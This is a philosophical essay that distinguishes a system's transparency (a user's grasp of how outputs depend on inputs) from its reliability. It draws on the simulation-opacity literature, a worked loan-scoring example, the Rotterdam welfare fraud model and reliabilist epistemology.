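# Transparency as an epistemic property of systems, and how it differs from reliability

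## What does it mean to call a system transparent?

A system is transparent to a user to the degree that the user can tell how its outputs depend on its inputs, and so anticipate when and why the outputs would change. Transparency differs from reliability, which is a system's tendency to give correct outputs over a stated range of cases. Philosophers of science took up the subject in the 2000s because scientists had come to depend on simulations whose calculations no person could check. Computer scientists have asked similar questions about programs that learn their rules from data.

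Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application, and a program gives her a credit score for the applicant. The facts about the applicant that go into the program are its inputs, and the score is its output. The model is the rule that turns the inputs into the output, whether a person wrote that rule or a program learned it from past cases. The score is decision support, meaning that the officer treats it as advice and makes the decision herself. A doctor who reads a program's estimate of a patient's risk of dying is in the same position.

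A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "this applicant would have scored higher if she had owed less relative to her credit limit." If that is true, her score depends counterfactually on her debt ratio, the amount she owes relative to her limit. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes how people exploit this dependence. The American company FICO trains its credit models with a fairly simple statistical method, partly so that people can interpret them, and the debt ratio is one of the inputs. An applicant can therefore raise her score by asking for a higher credit limit while spending no more than before, even though she is no better able to repay a loan. A loan officer who knows this can anticipate changes in the score that an officer who sees only the number can't. To the second officer, the system is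 opaque, which means it is not transparent.

### Four things that go by the same name

People call a system transparent on at least four different grounds. An organisation may disclose information about it, such as what data it uses and how well it did in tests. The organisation may go further and give access to the code and the parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that its makers set or that training produced. A person may be able to follow the steps from a particular input to its output. Or a person may know how the outputs depend on the inputs, which is the sense defined above. (Epistemologists also call a mental state transparent when a person who is in it can know that she is, which is a different subject.)

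Someone can have a system's disclosed materials, read its code and follow its steps, and still not know what its output depends on, as a fraud score from Rotterdam shows. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used a model to rank its welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud, and in an average year it picked about 1,000 of them for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent nearly two years obtaining the materials. The city handed over the list of variables, its own evaluations, a handbook for its data scientists, the source code and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, but later disclosed them by accident in a web file. None of the dozens of other cities the journalists contacted gave them as much.

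A person with enough patience could also follow the steps. The model consists of 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions such as whether the recipient is female. The answers lead to a value at the end of each tree, and the program adds these values and scales the total to a score between 0 and 1. Since no tree has more than nine questions, a person working out one recipient's score by hand would answer at most 4,500 questions.

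Yet a reader of these files could not tell whether being a woman raised a person's score. Comparing the average scores of women and men would not have settled it either, because the women in the data might have been younger, and youth might have been what raised the score. So the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored each person twice. They ran tests of this kind on all 315 inputs. Only after scoring altered records could they say what a change in a single fact about a recipient did to that recipient's score. (Whether the score was any good at finding fraud is a separate matter, one of reliability.)

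People learn even less about a system when its code is released without its parameters. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes the social network X's release of the code that picks posts for its main feed. A 2023 release had included the weights, which showed that a reply counted for as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the original author answered counted for as much as 75. X left the weights out of the new release, citing security, and also withheld the trained model that now ranks the posts. Users immediately began advising one another to post video or stick to one topic. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released.

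### Opacity as steps that nobody can check

The philosophical definitions come from the study of computer simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step, often because nobody can solve the model's equations on paper. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that in many simulations the path from the first state to the last is "epistemically opaque", because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps.

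Five years later, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defined opacity in general terms. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know some epistemically relevant element of it. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know all such elements. A proof that a student has not yet worked through is opaque to her only in the weaker sense, because she can study it. No amount of study will let a human examine every operation in a large simulation, and Humphreys concluded that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to us.

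Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds this definition unclear about what it means to "know" an element and which elements are relevant. Knowing an element might mean knowing that it exists, what it does, or that its result is correct. If the elements of a climate simulation are large, such as the model's solution for one moment in time, scientists can know them well enough by looking at the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If each element is a single addition, nobody can know them all, but it is hard to see why every addition should matter.

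A proposal by two other philosophers, Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, helps with both problems. They treat the process as an argument for its result. The relevant elements are then the steps of that argument, and the process is opaque to a person who cannot get access to all the steps and survey them. She may fail because the machine creates and discards the steps faster than she can record them. She may also have a complete record and no time to check it. (A justification is surveyable, on their account, if it is finite in length and someone can check it in finite time, with the amount of time depending on who is checking.)

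In Durán and Formanek's example, an engineer who already knows her processor's circuits writes a machine-code program that displays "hello world". The program is not opaque to her because she can justify every step, and she may count a circuit she understands as one step without re-examining its parts. This step-by-step justification is not possible for programs of any substantial size. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results of such programs if the process is reliable.

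Beisbart grants that this version escapes his dilemma, because the whole computation remains too long to check by hand however one divides it up. But it ties opacity to the worry that the machine may have calculated incorrectly, and the loan officer is missing something else. Suppose a clerk in Rotterdam checked every question behind one recipient's score. He would know that the score followed from the recipient's file and the model, but not whether it would have dropped had she been ten years older, unless he repeated the whole exercise with a different age. Beisbart himself proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise, which comes closer to the officer's problem.

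### Lipton's simulatable model

Lipton suggests that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, this means that she can take the inputs and parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce a prediction. He calls such a model simulatable. He admits that what counts as reasonable is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude.

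No family of models is transparent just because of its type. Lipton points out that a linear model with a very large number of inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, although many researchers had assumed that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. A tree that is twelve questions deep can have 4,096 endings, but any single case passes through only twelve questions, so a reader can easily follow one prediction but has no hope of taking in the whole tree.

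Lipton distinguishes simulatability from decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. He warns against trusting such explanations too far. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether someone can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. Researchers still use his three terms, though not always with his meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts all three but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output is fully open, regardless of how they were trained.

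The meaning of "simulatability" has also changed. Experimenters now use the word to mean how well people predict a system's outputs when asked, which they can measure. It has that meaning in the rest of this report.

### Creel's three forms

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that there are three forms of transparency, that each earlier account described only one of them, and that a person can have any one without the others.

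Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Creel gives climate models as an example of systems that lack it. Modellers build them over years from smaller models of the oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and add a patch whenever the parts fail to work together. The patches have no theoretical motivation and serve only to make the model run. After enough of them, the model may carry out a different algorithm from the one described on paper, and its makers may be unable to say which.

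Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. A scientist may know that her program should integrate a function, and she may use a ready-made routine to do it. If the routine accepts her data and returns a number without performing the calculation she expects, she gets no warning, and rereading her own code will not help because the problem is in code someone else wrote. When researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a large cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.

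Run transparency is knowledge of how a program actually ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, astronomers measure background radiation with telescopes carried by balloons, and at that height cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. The algorithm and code may be flawless, so studying them will not reveal the fault. Creel also includes faults in input data under run transparency. A reoffending risk score that uses prior arrests will carry over any racial bias in who gets arrested, and a defendant could not discover this from the code.

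Creel argues, against Lipton and Humphreys, that tracing a path from one input to one output does not make the whole system transparent. A very complicated program may have a few simple paths, such as one that immediately ends in an error message. If following a single path were enough, that program would count as transparent. She notes that Lipton's wording leaves open whether he meant one path or all of them. Requiring all of them would not work either, because there are infinitely many possible inputs and nobody can follow every path. A person needs to understand how the parts of the system relate to one another, so that they can work out how it will treat inputs they have never tried.

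This seems right, and it applies to the Rotterdam clerk. If the recipient's age were different, she might take another branch in dozens of the trees, so the path he has already traced is little help in predicting where she would end up. Creel similarly argues that someone who has a neural network's weights could in principle follow a picture through thousands of artificial neurons to its final label and still not know why the network produced that label or how much each neuron contributed.

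### Transparent to whom?

From here on, transparency means a user's knowledge of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, the last of the four meanings above. This knowledge lets her infer what would happen if the inputs were different. Disclosure, access to code and steps that someone can follow can give her this knowledge, but the Rotterdam case shows that a person can have them and still lack it.

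Transparency in this sense concerns the system and leaves open how the system relates to the world. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif reports a distinction between lacking insight into how a model operates and lacking insight into what it represents. The Lighthouse journalists found that speaking poor Dutch raised the scores of the profiles they tested. They could know this with confidence without knowing whether or how speaking poor Dutch is related to fraud.

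Transparency is also always relative to a person. Greif argues that opacity varies with the person because people differ in what they already know about a system and in what they want from it, and because humans in general can take in only so much information. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that opacity comes in degrees and that a process can be more opaque to the same person at one time than at another.

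Beisbart suggests that when writers call a simulation opaque without saying to whom, they mean opaque to a person of average ability. This assumption is harmless for simulations, which nobody can check by hand. It works badly for decision support, where the statistician who built a score and the caseworker who reads it may be equally able but know very different things about it. Creel deliberately restricts her account to skilled creators and users, so it leaves out most of the people who receive scores as advice, as well as the people the scores are about. In Rotterdam, the model file stayed the same while journalists tested it, and it became much less opaque to them but no less opaque to a welfare recipient under investigation.

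## What must users grasp to anticipate when and why an output changes?

Suppose the loan officer's program uses a very simple rule. It takes the applicant's yearly income and her debt, both in thousands, and calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

The program recommends approval if the score is 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 scores 80 − 36 = 44, so the program recommends refusal. If her income had been 43, or her debt 10, she would have scored 50 and the program would have recommended approval.

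An officer who knows the rule can work all this out in her head, unlike one who sees only the word "refuse". Philosophers have studied this difference mainly as a question about explanation and understanding in science, but most of what they say also applies to a loan program.

### What if things had been different?

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, Intervention*, argued that a good explanation shows why people could have expected an event and lets them work out how it would have changed under other conditions. He called the latter answering "what if things had been different" questions. One of his examples is the formula for the electric field near a long charged wire. A physicist can use it to calculate the field at the distance where she measured it and to infer that the field would be half as strong at twice the distance.

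Predicting an output is much easier than knowing the reason for it. Suppose that everyone who applied at one branch this year had large debts, and the program recommended refusing them all because of those debts. An officer could predict the next refusal from the name of the branch, but telling the applicant to try another branch would be bad advice.

Hitchcock and Woodward therefore read these questions as being about idealised interventions, in which someone changes one factor and the change affects the outcome only through that factor. Controlled experiments come close to this, and so did the Lighthouse journalists when they set everyone's sex to female and left the rest of each Rotterdam record unchanged.

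Interventions are unusually easy with a program, because anyone with access can change one number in a file and hold the others fixed. It is harder to change only one thing in a person's life. If the applicant had really earned 3,000 more, she might have borrowed another 1,000 against it, and with an income of 43 and a debt of 13 she would have scored only 47. An officer who knows the rule can therefore be sure what she would have scored if the file had listed an income of 43, but not what she would have scored if she had actually earned that much.

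Early versions of this theory count causal information as explanatory because people can use it to answer what-if questions. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, points out that this gives no reason to think a biologist's explanation is ever better than a fine-grained physical one. Programs raise the same difficulty. A complete description of a neural network, including all its weights, settles every what-if question about its outputs, yet hardly anyone could use it to answer those questions unaided. So an account of transparency also has to cover what a person can do with the information she has.

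### Hills's six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills proposed an account of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists the six abilities that, on her view, people have when they understand why something is so. They can follow someone else's explanation, put it in their own words, infer the outcome from the explanation, and give the explanation when told the outcome. In similar cases, they can also infer how the outcome would change if the explanatory facts changed, and say which facts would explain a different outcome. Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees.

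Suppose a colleague tells the officer that the program recommended refusal because the applicant's debt was too high for her income. The explanation is true, and the officer can repeat it, rephrase it and give it when the applicant asks. Beisbart thinks that the first four abilities add little of interest once someone knows the explanation, and the example supports him. The officer still can't say whether a debt of 11 would have been low enough. (It wouldn't have been, because the score would have been 47.) To answer that, the officer has to work out the output from the changed input.

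The applicant is six points short of approval. To tell the applicant what would have secured it, a user has to reason backward from that shortfall. A user who knows the rule can work out that 3,000 more income, 2,000 less debt, or a mixture such as 1,500 more income and 1,000 less debt would have been enough.

Someone who can draw such inferences has what Hills calls "cognitive control", which the officer who has only heard her colleague's explanation lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Hills's example of someone who accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. He may have only a dim sense of how that duty supports the claim that giving is right. Car mechanics, by contrast, can often anticipate how a change in one part of an engine will affect the others, even in an engine they have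 never seen.

Some philosophers doubt that understanding takes any special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would also have got the colour right had it been different. Christoph Kelp imagines an all-knowing being who never draws an inference because she already knows what follows from what. She seems to understand everything without manipulating anything in her mind. Philosophers who tie understanding to abilities can reply that knowing everything isn't enough for understanding it, though this is more or less what Kelp disputes.

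This dispute matters little for users of decision support. Kelp's being would know what the program would do with any file, while a loan officer has to work it out, but both need to have the right answer when it is called for. The loan officer's own impression of whether she can predict the program is a poor guide to whether she can. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports work by the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

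### Knowing the direction without the numbers

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) set a fairly low standard for how exact predictions must be. They consider a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving particles can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder and more often. Which theories meet the standard depends on the context and can change over time.

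de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, adds that the theory need not be true, because scientists can use idealised and even fictional models to predict how a system will behave. An officer could likewise get by with a simplified picture of her program, as long as the answers she draws from it are right.

An officer who knows only that income raises the score and debt lowers it meets this qualitative standard. The table compares her with an officer who knows the whole rule and another who knows only that the program recommended refusing the original applicant, who had an income of 40 and a debt of 12.

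| Changed application | Officer who knows the rule | Officer who knows the direction | Officer who knows only the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 11 | Refuse, score 47 | Higher score, recommendation unclear | Can't say |
| Income 43, debt 12 | Approve, score 50 | Higher score, recommendation unclear | Can't say |
| Income 45, debt 14 | Refuse, score 48 | Can't say | Can't say |
| Income 38, debt 13 | Refuse, score 37 | Refuse | Can't say |

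The second officer can promise an applicant that paying off debt will never lower the applicant's score, and she knows that anyone with less income and more debt than the applicant will also get a refusal. But she cannot tell whether an improvement is large enough to reverse the refusal, or what will happen if income and debt both rise. An applicant who narrowly missed the threshold is likely to ask about these changes.

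### Why did the model predict 0.44 metres?

Beisbart uses the abilities Hills describes to define opacity. In his example, HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Someone could try to explain this figure through the electrical events in the computer or through the program's calculations, but both explanations are far too complicated for anyone to know.

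A scientist can explain the output in the model's own terms. To do so, she has to know the model's starting state, the equations for its atmosphere and ocean, and that the program solves those equations closely enough. The last point is hard to establish, but scientists can often make a strong enough case for it. On Beisbart's account, if she knows these things and sees that the program returned 0.44, she knows why the figure arose.

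But she can't say what figure other assumptions would have given. If her colleagues changed the way the model represents clouds, she couldn't work out the new figure herself, because nobody can solve the equations on paper and a simulation of 110 years, at one step per half hour, has about 1.9 million steps. It is just as difficult to reason backward and work out what would have to be different for the model to predict 0.32 metres. She knows why the model predicted 0.44 metres but does not understand why. Beisbart counts a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know or to understand why it produces its results, so the simulation is opaque.

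Even perfect checking would not show users why an output changes. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows and has verified every relevant calculation in a simulation. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not grasp that the earlier value partly explains the later one. She also cannot say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. She is in much the same position as the Rotterdam clerk who has checked every question behind a single score.

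Beisbart's account sets a high bar for understanding. A critic could say that de Regt and Dieks would credit climate scientists with plenty of understanding, since they know many qualitative consequences of their models. Beisbart can accept this because he holds that both understanding and opacity come in degrees. But then simply calling a model opaque leaves out how exact an answer someone wanted.

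### A definition with four qualifications

A loan officer may need only a rough answer to a what-if question, or she may have only a minute to find it. A definition should therefore state such things openly:

A system is transparent to a user to the degree that she can correctly infer how its output would change under a range of variations, and which of those variations would produce a particular different output. How transparent it is to her depends on the range considered, how precise her inferences must be, and how much effort she can put into them.

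Let f(x) be the system's output for an input x, and let R be the range, a set of changed inputs. For each input x′ in R, the user infers an output g(x′), which is right if it is within a margin ε of f(x′). Her forward grasp is the share of inputs in R for which she can infer a right answer with at most c units of effort each. Her backward grasp is the share of different outputs y for which she can name, within the same effort limit, an input x′ in R such that f(x′) is within ε of y. If the output is a recommendation instead of a number, her answer is right if it names the recommendation the system would make.

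There are 80 possible applications with an income from 36 to 45 and a debt from 8 to 15, in whole thousands. An officer who knows the rule can infer the recommendation for all 80. An officer who knows only the direction, and that the program recommended refusing the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12, can infer it for the 20 applications with an income of at most 40 and a debt of at least 12, but has to guess for the other 60.

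The word "infer" matters because people can also get answers right by guessing. The program recommends refusal for 50 of the 80 applications, so someone who knew nothing about the rule could get 50 right by always answering "refuse". The second officer would get fewer right if she answered only when she was sure. If we judged transparency by counting right answers, we could wrongly conclude that a system is transparent to someone who has no idea what its output depends on.

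The user has to be part of the definition because the officer and the applicant may know very different things about the same program. The range of changes matters because people usually know some parts of a system better than others. Suppose the program also recommends refusing everyone under 21, whatever their score, and the officer doesn't know this. The program is transparent to her for changes in the income and debt of an applicant who is 21 or older, but opaque for changes in age. The range can also include changes to the system itself. Beisbart's scientists want to know what would happen if the starting conditions or model assumptions were different, or if the program failed to work as intended, whereas a loan officer mostly needs to know about different applicants.

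Officers' knowledge of the program can vary in precision, from the direction of each factor's effect to the exact rule. An officer somewhere in between might believe that cutting debt by 1,000 is worth as much as earning 2,000 more, when it is worth as much as earning 1,500 more. If she knows that 3,000 more income would have been enough, she will conclude that 1,500 less debt would have been enough too. But an income of 40 with a debt of 10.5 scores 48.5, and the program would still recommend refusal. She knows enough to advise people to pay off debt, but not enough to tell this applicant how much.

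Almost any program would be transparent to anyone with a copy of it if there were no limit on the time and effort they could spend. The Rotterdam clerk could repeat his calculation with a different age once, perhaps for a court case, but not for every person he deals with in a week.

### An officer who has memorised the answers

Suppose an officer has memorised the program's recommendation for all 5,151 combinations of income up to 100 and debt up to 50, in whole thousands. She answers forward and backward questions correctly, yet she seems to lack an explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia's example of someone who knows a lot but understands very little is a student who memorises many facts from a textbook. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, also thinks that people can explain and understand very little if they have only a mapping from inputs to outputs.

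By the definition above, the program is transparent to this officer over the combinations she has memorised. That seems right, because she can tell the applicant everything about those combinations that an officer with the rule could. (Neither officer knows why the bank weighs debt more heavily than income, but that is a question about the people who designed the rule.) However, she can't tell what the program would recommend for an income of 42.5 and a debt of 11.5, which falls between memorised combinations with different recommendations. If the bank raises the threshold to 55, the officer who knows the rule can tell the applicant that he now needs 5,500 more in income, while the other officer has to memorise a new table.

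Memorising also quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Even if each of the Rotterdam model's 315 inputs could take only two values, the number of entries in a full table would be 95 digits long. Kelp's all-knowing being could memorise such a table, but real users need something shorter that they can apply to new cases. This is one reason why memorised answers and understanding rarely go together in practice.

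Sullivan adds that background knowledge can make up for much of what a user doesn't know about a system's inner workings. Suppose a sealed machine turns 4 into 24 and 5 into 120. Someone who has never heard of factorials sees only pairs of numbers. Someone who knows what factorials are, and that the machine computes them, can predict its output for 6 without knowing how it does the multiplication.

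### Running the system again

An officer who doesn't know the rule may still be able to change the debt in the applicant's file, rerun the program and read the new recommendation. If she can do this for any change she likes, it is hard to see in what sense the program is still opaque to her.

Beisbart discusses this objection for simulations, which scientists often rerun for this purpose. One team of climate scientists changed various settings, such as how readily substances spread through the ocean, to understand how they affected future climate change. The changes had only a small effect on the predicted temperature, and the team wrote that the next stage would be to understand why. The team had learned from the reruns what would happen in the cases they tried, but did not yet understand the reason for it.

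His main reply is that running the model takes a lot of computing time. He cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of the Met Office model took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. At that rate, answering a single what-if question about the years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days of processor time. A scientist may not have that much processor time, and even if she does, she has to wait for the answer instead of inferring it.

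Scientists could also run a simulation so many times that they learn to anticipate its results. Beisbart agrees that this helps, but it needs even more computing. Scientists will usually learn only the direction of a change, for example that increasing one variable brings more rain, when they often want a number. They also won't learn what would happen if the hardware were faulty unless they run still more tests.

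The point about computing time is convincing for climate models but doesn't apply to a loan program that returns an answer in a second. Another reply Beisbart considers is that opacity concerns the relation between people and machines, so work done by the machine shouldn't count as something the person can do. He finds this plausible but doesn't commit to it. He already allows scientists to run a program to check it, and it's unclear why they couldn't also run it to understand it. Some philosophers, including Humphreys, have suggested that the knower may now be a person and a machine coupled together. Beisbart leaves open what opacity would mean for such a pair.

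With the definition above, we can describe the situation without settling that question. The program may be fairly transparent to an officer who can rerun it and opaque to one who can't, because they are different users. The applicant, who probably can't rerun it either, is a third user.

Even the first officer has to think of the right changes to try. If she tries debts of 11 and 10, she learns roughly where the threshold lies for this applicant, but not where it lies for someone with an income of 45. To find all the changes that would have led to approval, she needs a systematic search, which software can also carry out. If she tries enough cases, though, she may notice that cutting debt by 1,000 always does as much as adding 1,500 to income. She can then answer most questions about income and debt without running the program.

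### Understanding the program and understanding the borrower

All of these abilities concern the program, not the applicant. An officer can be certain that the program would have recommended approval if the applicant's debt had been 10, yet have no idea whether she would have repaid the loan with that debt, as with poor Dutch and fraud in Rotterdam.

Sullivan draws this distinction for scientific models, using the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of different races. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated, even though each coin would stay put with only 30 per cent of its own kind around it. Anyone can quickly learn the rule and see what it does.

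Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. When he introduced it, there was no empirical evidence that segregation had arisen this way in any real city. Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for cases like this, where scientists have too little evidence connecting a model to what it represents. Years later, researchers found limited evidence that such preferences do contribute to segregation. That evidence let people learn more about cities from the model, even though the model itself was no easier to follow.

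Sullivan concludes that scientists can gain understanding of the world from an opaque model if they have good evidence linking the model to what it represents. They don't need to know whether someone ran Schelling's model on a computer or with coins, and she argues that many of the details inside a neural network matter just as little. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022), a later chapter, connects this with the common view that a model explains when its counterfactual inferences are true of its target. On that view, the loan rule would help to explain repayment only if changes in income and debt made people more or less likely to repay, and the bank would have to study borrowers to find out whether they do.

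Philosophers still disagree about her comparison with simple models such as Schelling's. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, discusses machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which capture how something behaves without describing the mechanism.

Sullivan's conclusion also requires more transparency than it may seem to. She accepts that nobody can learn much from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs, and that scientists need a general idea of which features it relies on. For example, they use maps of the most influential parts of a picture to check whether a model meant to tell dogs from wolves is responding to snow in the background. Similarly, a bank needs to know that its program relies on debt, or nobody there will think to check whether people with more debt are in fact less likely to repay.

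## How is transparency different from reliability?

The bank can only tell whether its program picks borrowers well by looking at what borrowers do. Let t(x) be the correct answer for an application x, which is "approve" if the applicant would repay the loan and "refuse" if she wouldn't. The program is reliable over a range of applications if its output f(x) usually equals t(x). Transparency instead concerns how well the output g(x) that an officer infers matches f(x), whatever borrowers do.

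A system's transparency and reliability can each change without the other. Suppose a loan officer knows the rule a program uses to recommend whether to approve loans. If a recession makes more borrowers default, the program may become less reliable, but she can predict its recommendations as well as before. If she retires and her replacement doesn't know the rule, the program is opaque to him but as reliable as it was. Transparency to a person depends on that person knowing something about the program, while a program can be reliable without anyone knowing that it is.

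### Track record and tendency

Much of the philosophical work on reliability comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Alvin Goldman set out the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) explains that a process is usually defined as reliable if it produces a high ratio of true to false beliefs in some relevant range of situations. This definition leaves the required ratio vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it need not be 100 per cent but should presumably be well above 50.

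This ratio could be a frequency, the share of outputs that have actually been correct, or a propensity, the share that would be correct across the whole range of cases, including those that have never come up. A clock stopped at ten past four has a perfect record if its owner only checks it at that time. A new thermometer may be excellent but has no record yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows either reading. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, prefers propensity and follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable instrument is one that would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases if those cases arose.

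A bank deciding whether to use its program next year needs to know the propensity. Nobody can observe that directly, so the claim that a program is reliable is always partly a claim about applications that nobody has tested. A test is evidence for the claim. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain that the success rate in a test is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new cases if the test cases and the new cases come at random from the same population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how misleading such a test is likely to be. With N test cases, the chance that the success rate is off by δ or more is at most

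2e^(−2Nδ²)

With 1,000 test cases, the chance that a program's score is off by five percentage points or more is less than 1.4 per cent. But this is only true if the developers keep the test cases out of the training data. If they try many versions of a program and pick the one that does best on the test, its score will tend to be too high.

Durán describes a program that did well in testing but whose outputs he thinks nobody is justified in believing. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Durán reports that it was right about 95 per cent of the time. (The figure is actually the AUC, the probability that a random photo from one group gets a higher score than a random photo from the other, not the share of photos classified correctly.) When Wu and Zhang shuffled the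 labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had presumably found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

Durán objects that developers can fairly easily manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and settings, and that facial features alone don't justify believing that a person is a criminal. He also wonders whether the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photos.

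### One program at two branches

Suppose the bank tests its loan program on 1,000 past borrowers. Of these, 900 had steady incomes, and the program classifies 882 of them (98 per cent) correctly. The other 100 had incomes that rose and fell sharply. The program uses only last year's income, which is a poor guide to what these people can afford, and it classifies only 50 of them correctly. The bank reports the overall accuracy, which is 932 out of 1,000, or 93.2 per cent.

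Now the bank starts using the program at a branch in a fishing town, where half the applicants have incomes of this unusual kind. If u is the share of unusual cases, the program's accuracy is

0.98 × (1 − u) + 0.50 × u = 0.98 − 0.48u

With u at one half, that comes to 74 per cent. The program has not changed, and the test was accurate for the people it covered, but the figure of 93.2 per cent applied only to a population in which one applicant in ten had an unusual income.

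Someone therefore has to choose the range, and philosophers have found it hard to say what makes one choice right, a difficulty called the generality problem. Suppose a woman looks out of her window one sunny Tuesday and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside. We can describe the process that produced her belief as perception, vision, vision in good light, or vision on a Tuesday, and each of these can have a different success rate. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argue that reliabilists have no satisfactory way to decide which rate determines whether her belief is justified.

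Beddor discusses an answer from Jack Lyons, who counts only factors that systematically affect how the mind processes information. These include the light and the woman's attention, but not the day of the week. This seems to me a better answer for eyesight than for the loan program. The program never receives an applicant's earlier income figures, so variation in income doesn't affect its calculation, but it does determine whether the program's reliability is 98 or 50 per cent. The bank therefore has to consider facts about applicants that the program doesn't use as well as those it does.

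### Four combinations

Here is an everyday example of each way in which the two properties can combine.

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent to the user** | A balance, for a shopkeeper who knows that the heavier side sinks | A bathroom scale, for an owner who knows that it reads 3 kilos too high |
| **Opaque to the user** | A phone's estimate of arrival time, for a driver who has no idea what goes into it | A vending machine that often drops the wrong snack, in no pattern its customers can find |

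A bathroom scale always reads 3 kilos too high. Its owner knows this and can subtract 3 kilos to get her correct weight, but a guest who doesn't know about the error will believe the reading. The scale is equally unreliable for both of them, but it is much more useful to the owner.

A system can also be reliable and transparent without being useful. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, imagines a factory in which exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. The managers give two workers, Smith and Jones, a detector each. Smith ignores his, plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 999 times in 1,000 but never catches a defective one. Jones tests each widget carefully but makes a mistake about three times in 1,000. Smith is more reliable than Jones, and anyone who has watched him work can predict his next stamp with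 certainty.

Yet Smith's stamp doesn't depend on the widget. If the one in front of him were defective, he would still stamp it "OK", whereas Jones would probably catch it. Adler concludes that Jones can know that a widget is fine and Smith can't, and that a high ratio of true beliefs is therefore not enough for knowledge. A manager who saw only the two success rates would keep Smith. To see why that would be a mistake, she would have to know what each worker's verdict depends on.

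Jones is right 99.7 per cent of the time overall, but only about a quarter of the time when she says that a widget is defective. Out of a million widgets, 1,000 are defective, and she catches about 997 of them but also wrongly rejects about 2,997 good ones. She is still useful, since the managers can now recheck about 4,000 widgets instead of a million. The choice of range matters for Jones's success rate too, because a user who has just received a particular output wants to know how often outputs of that kind are right.

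### Norman and Truetemp

Philosophers have imagined people who have a reliable source of beliefs but no insight into it. Laurence BonJour's Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches are always correct. He has never checked whether he has this power and has no evidence either way. One day he has a hunch that the president is in New York, and he believes it. According to the simplest form of reliabilism, his belief is justified because a reliable process produced it.

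BonJour thinks this is plainly wrong. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to, so that belief can't justify his belief about the president. If he doesn't believe he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to give up his belief about it.

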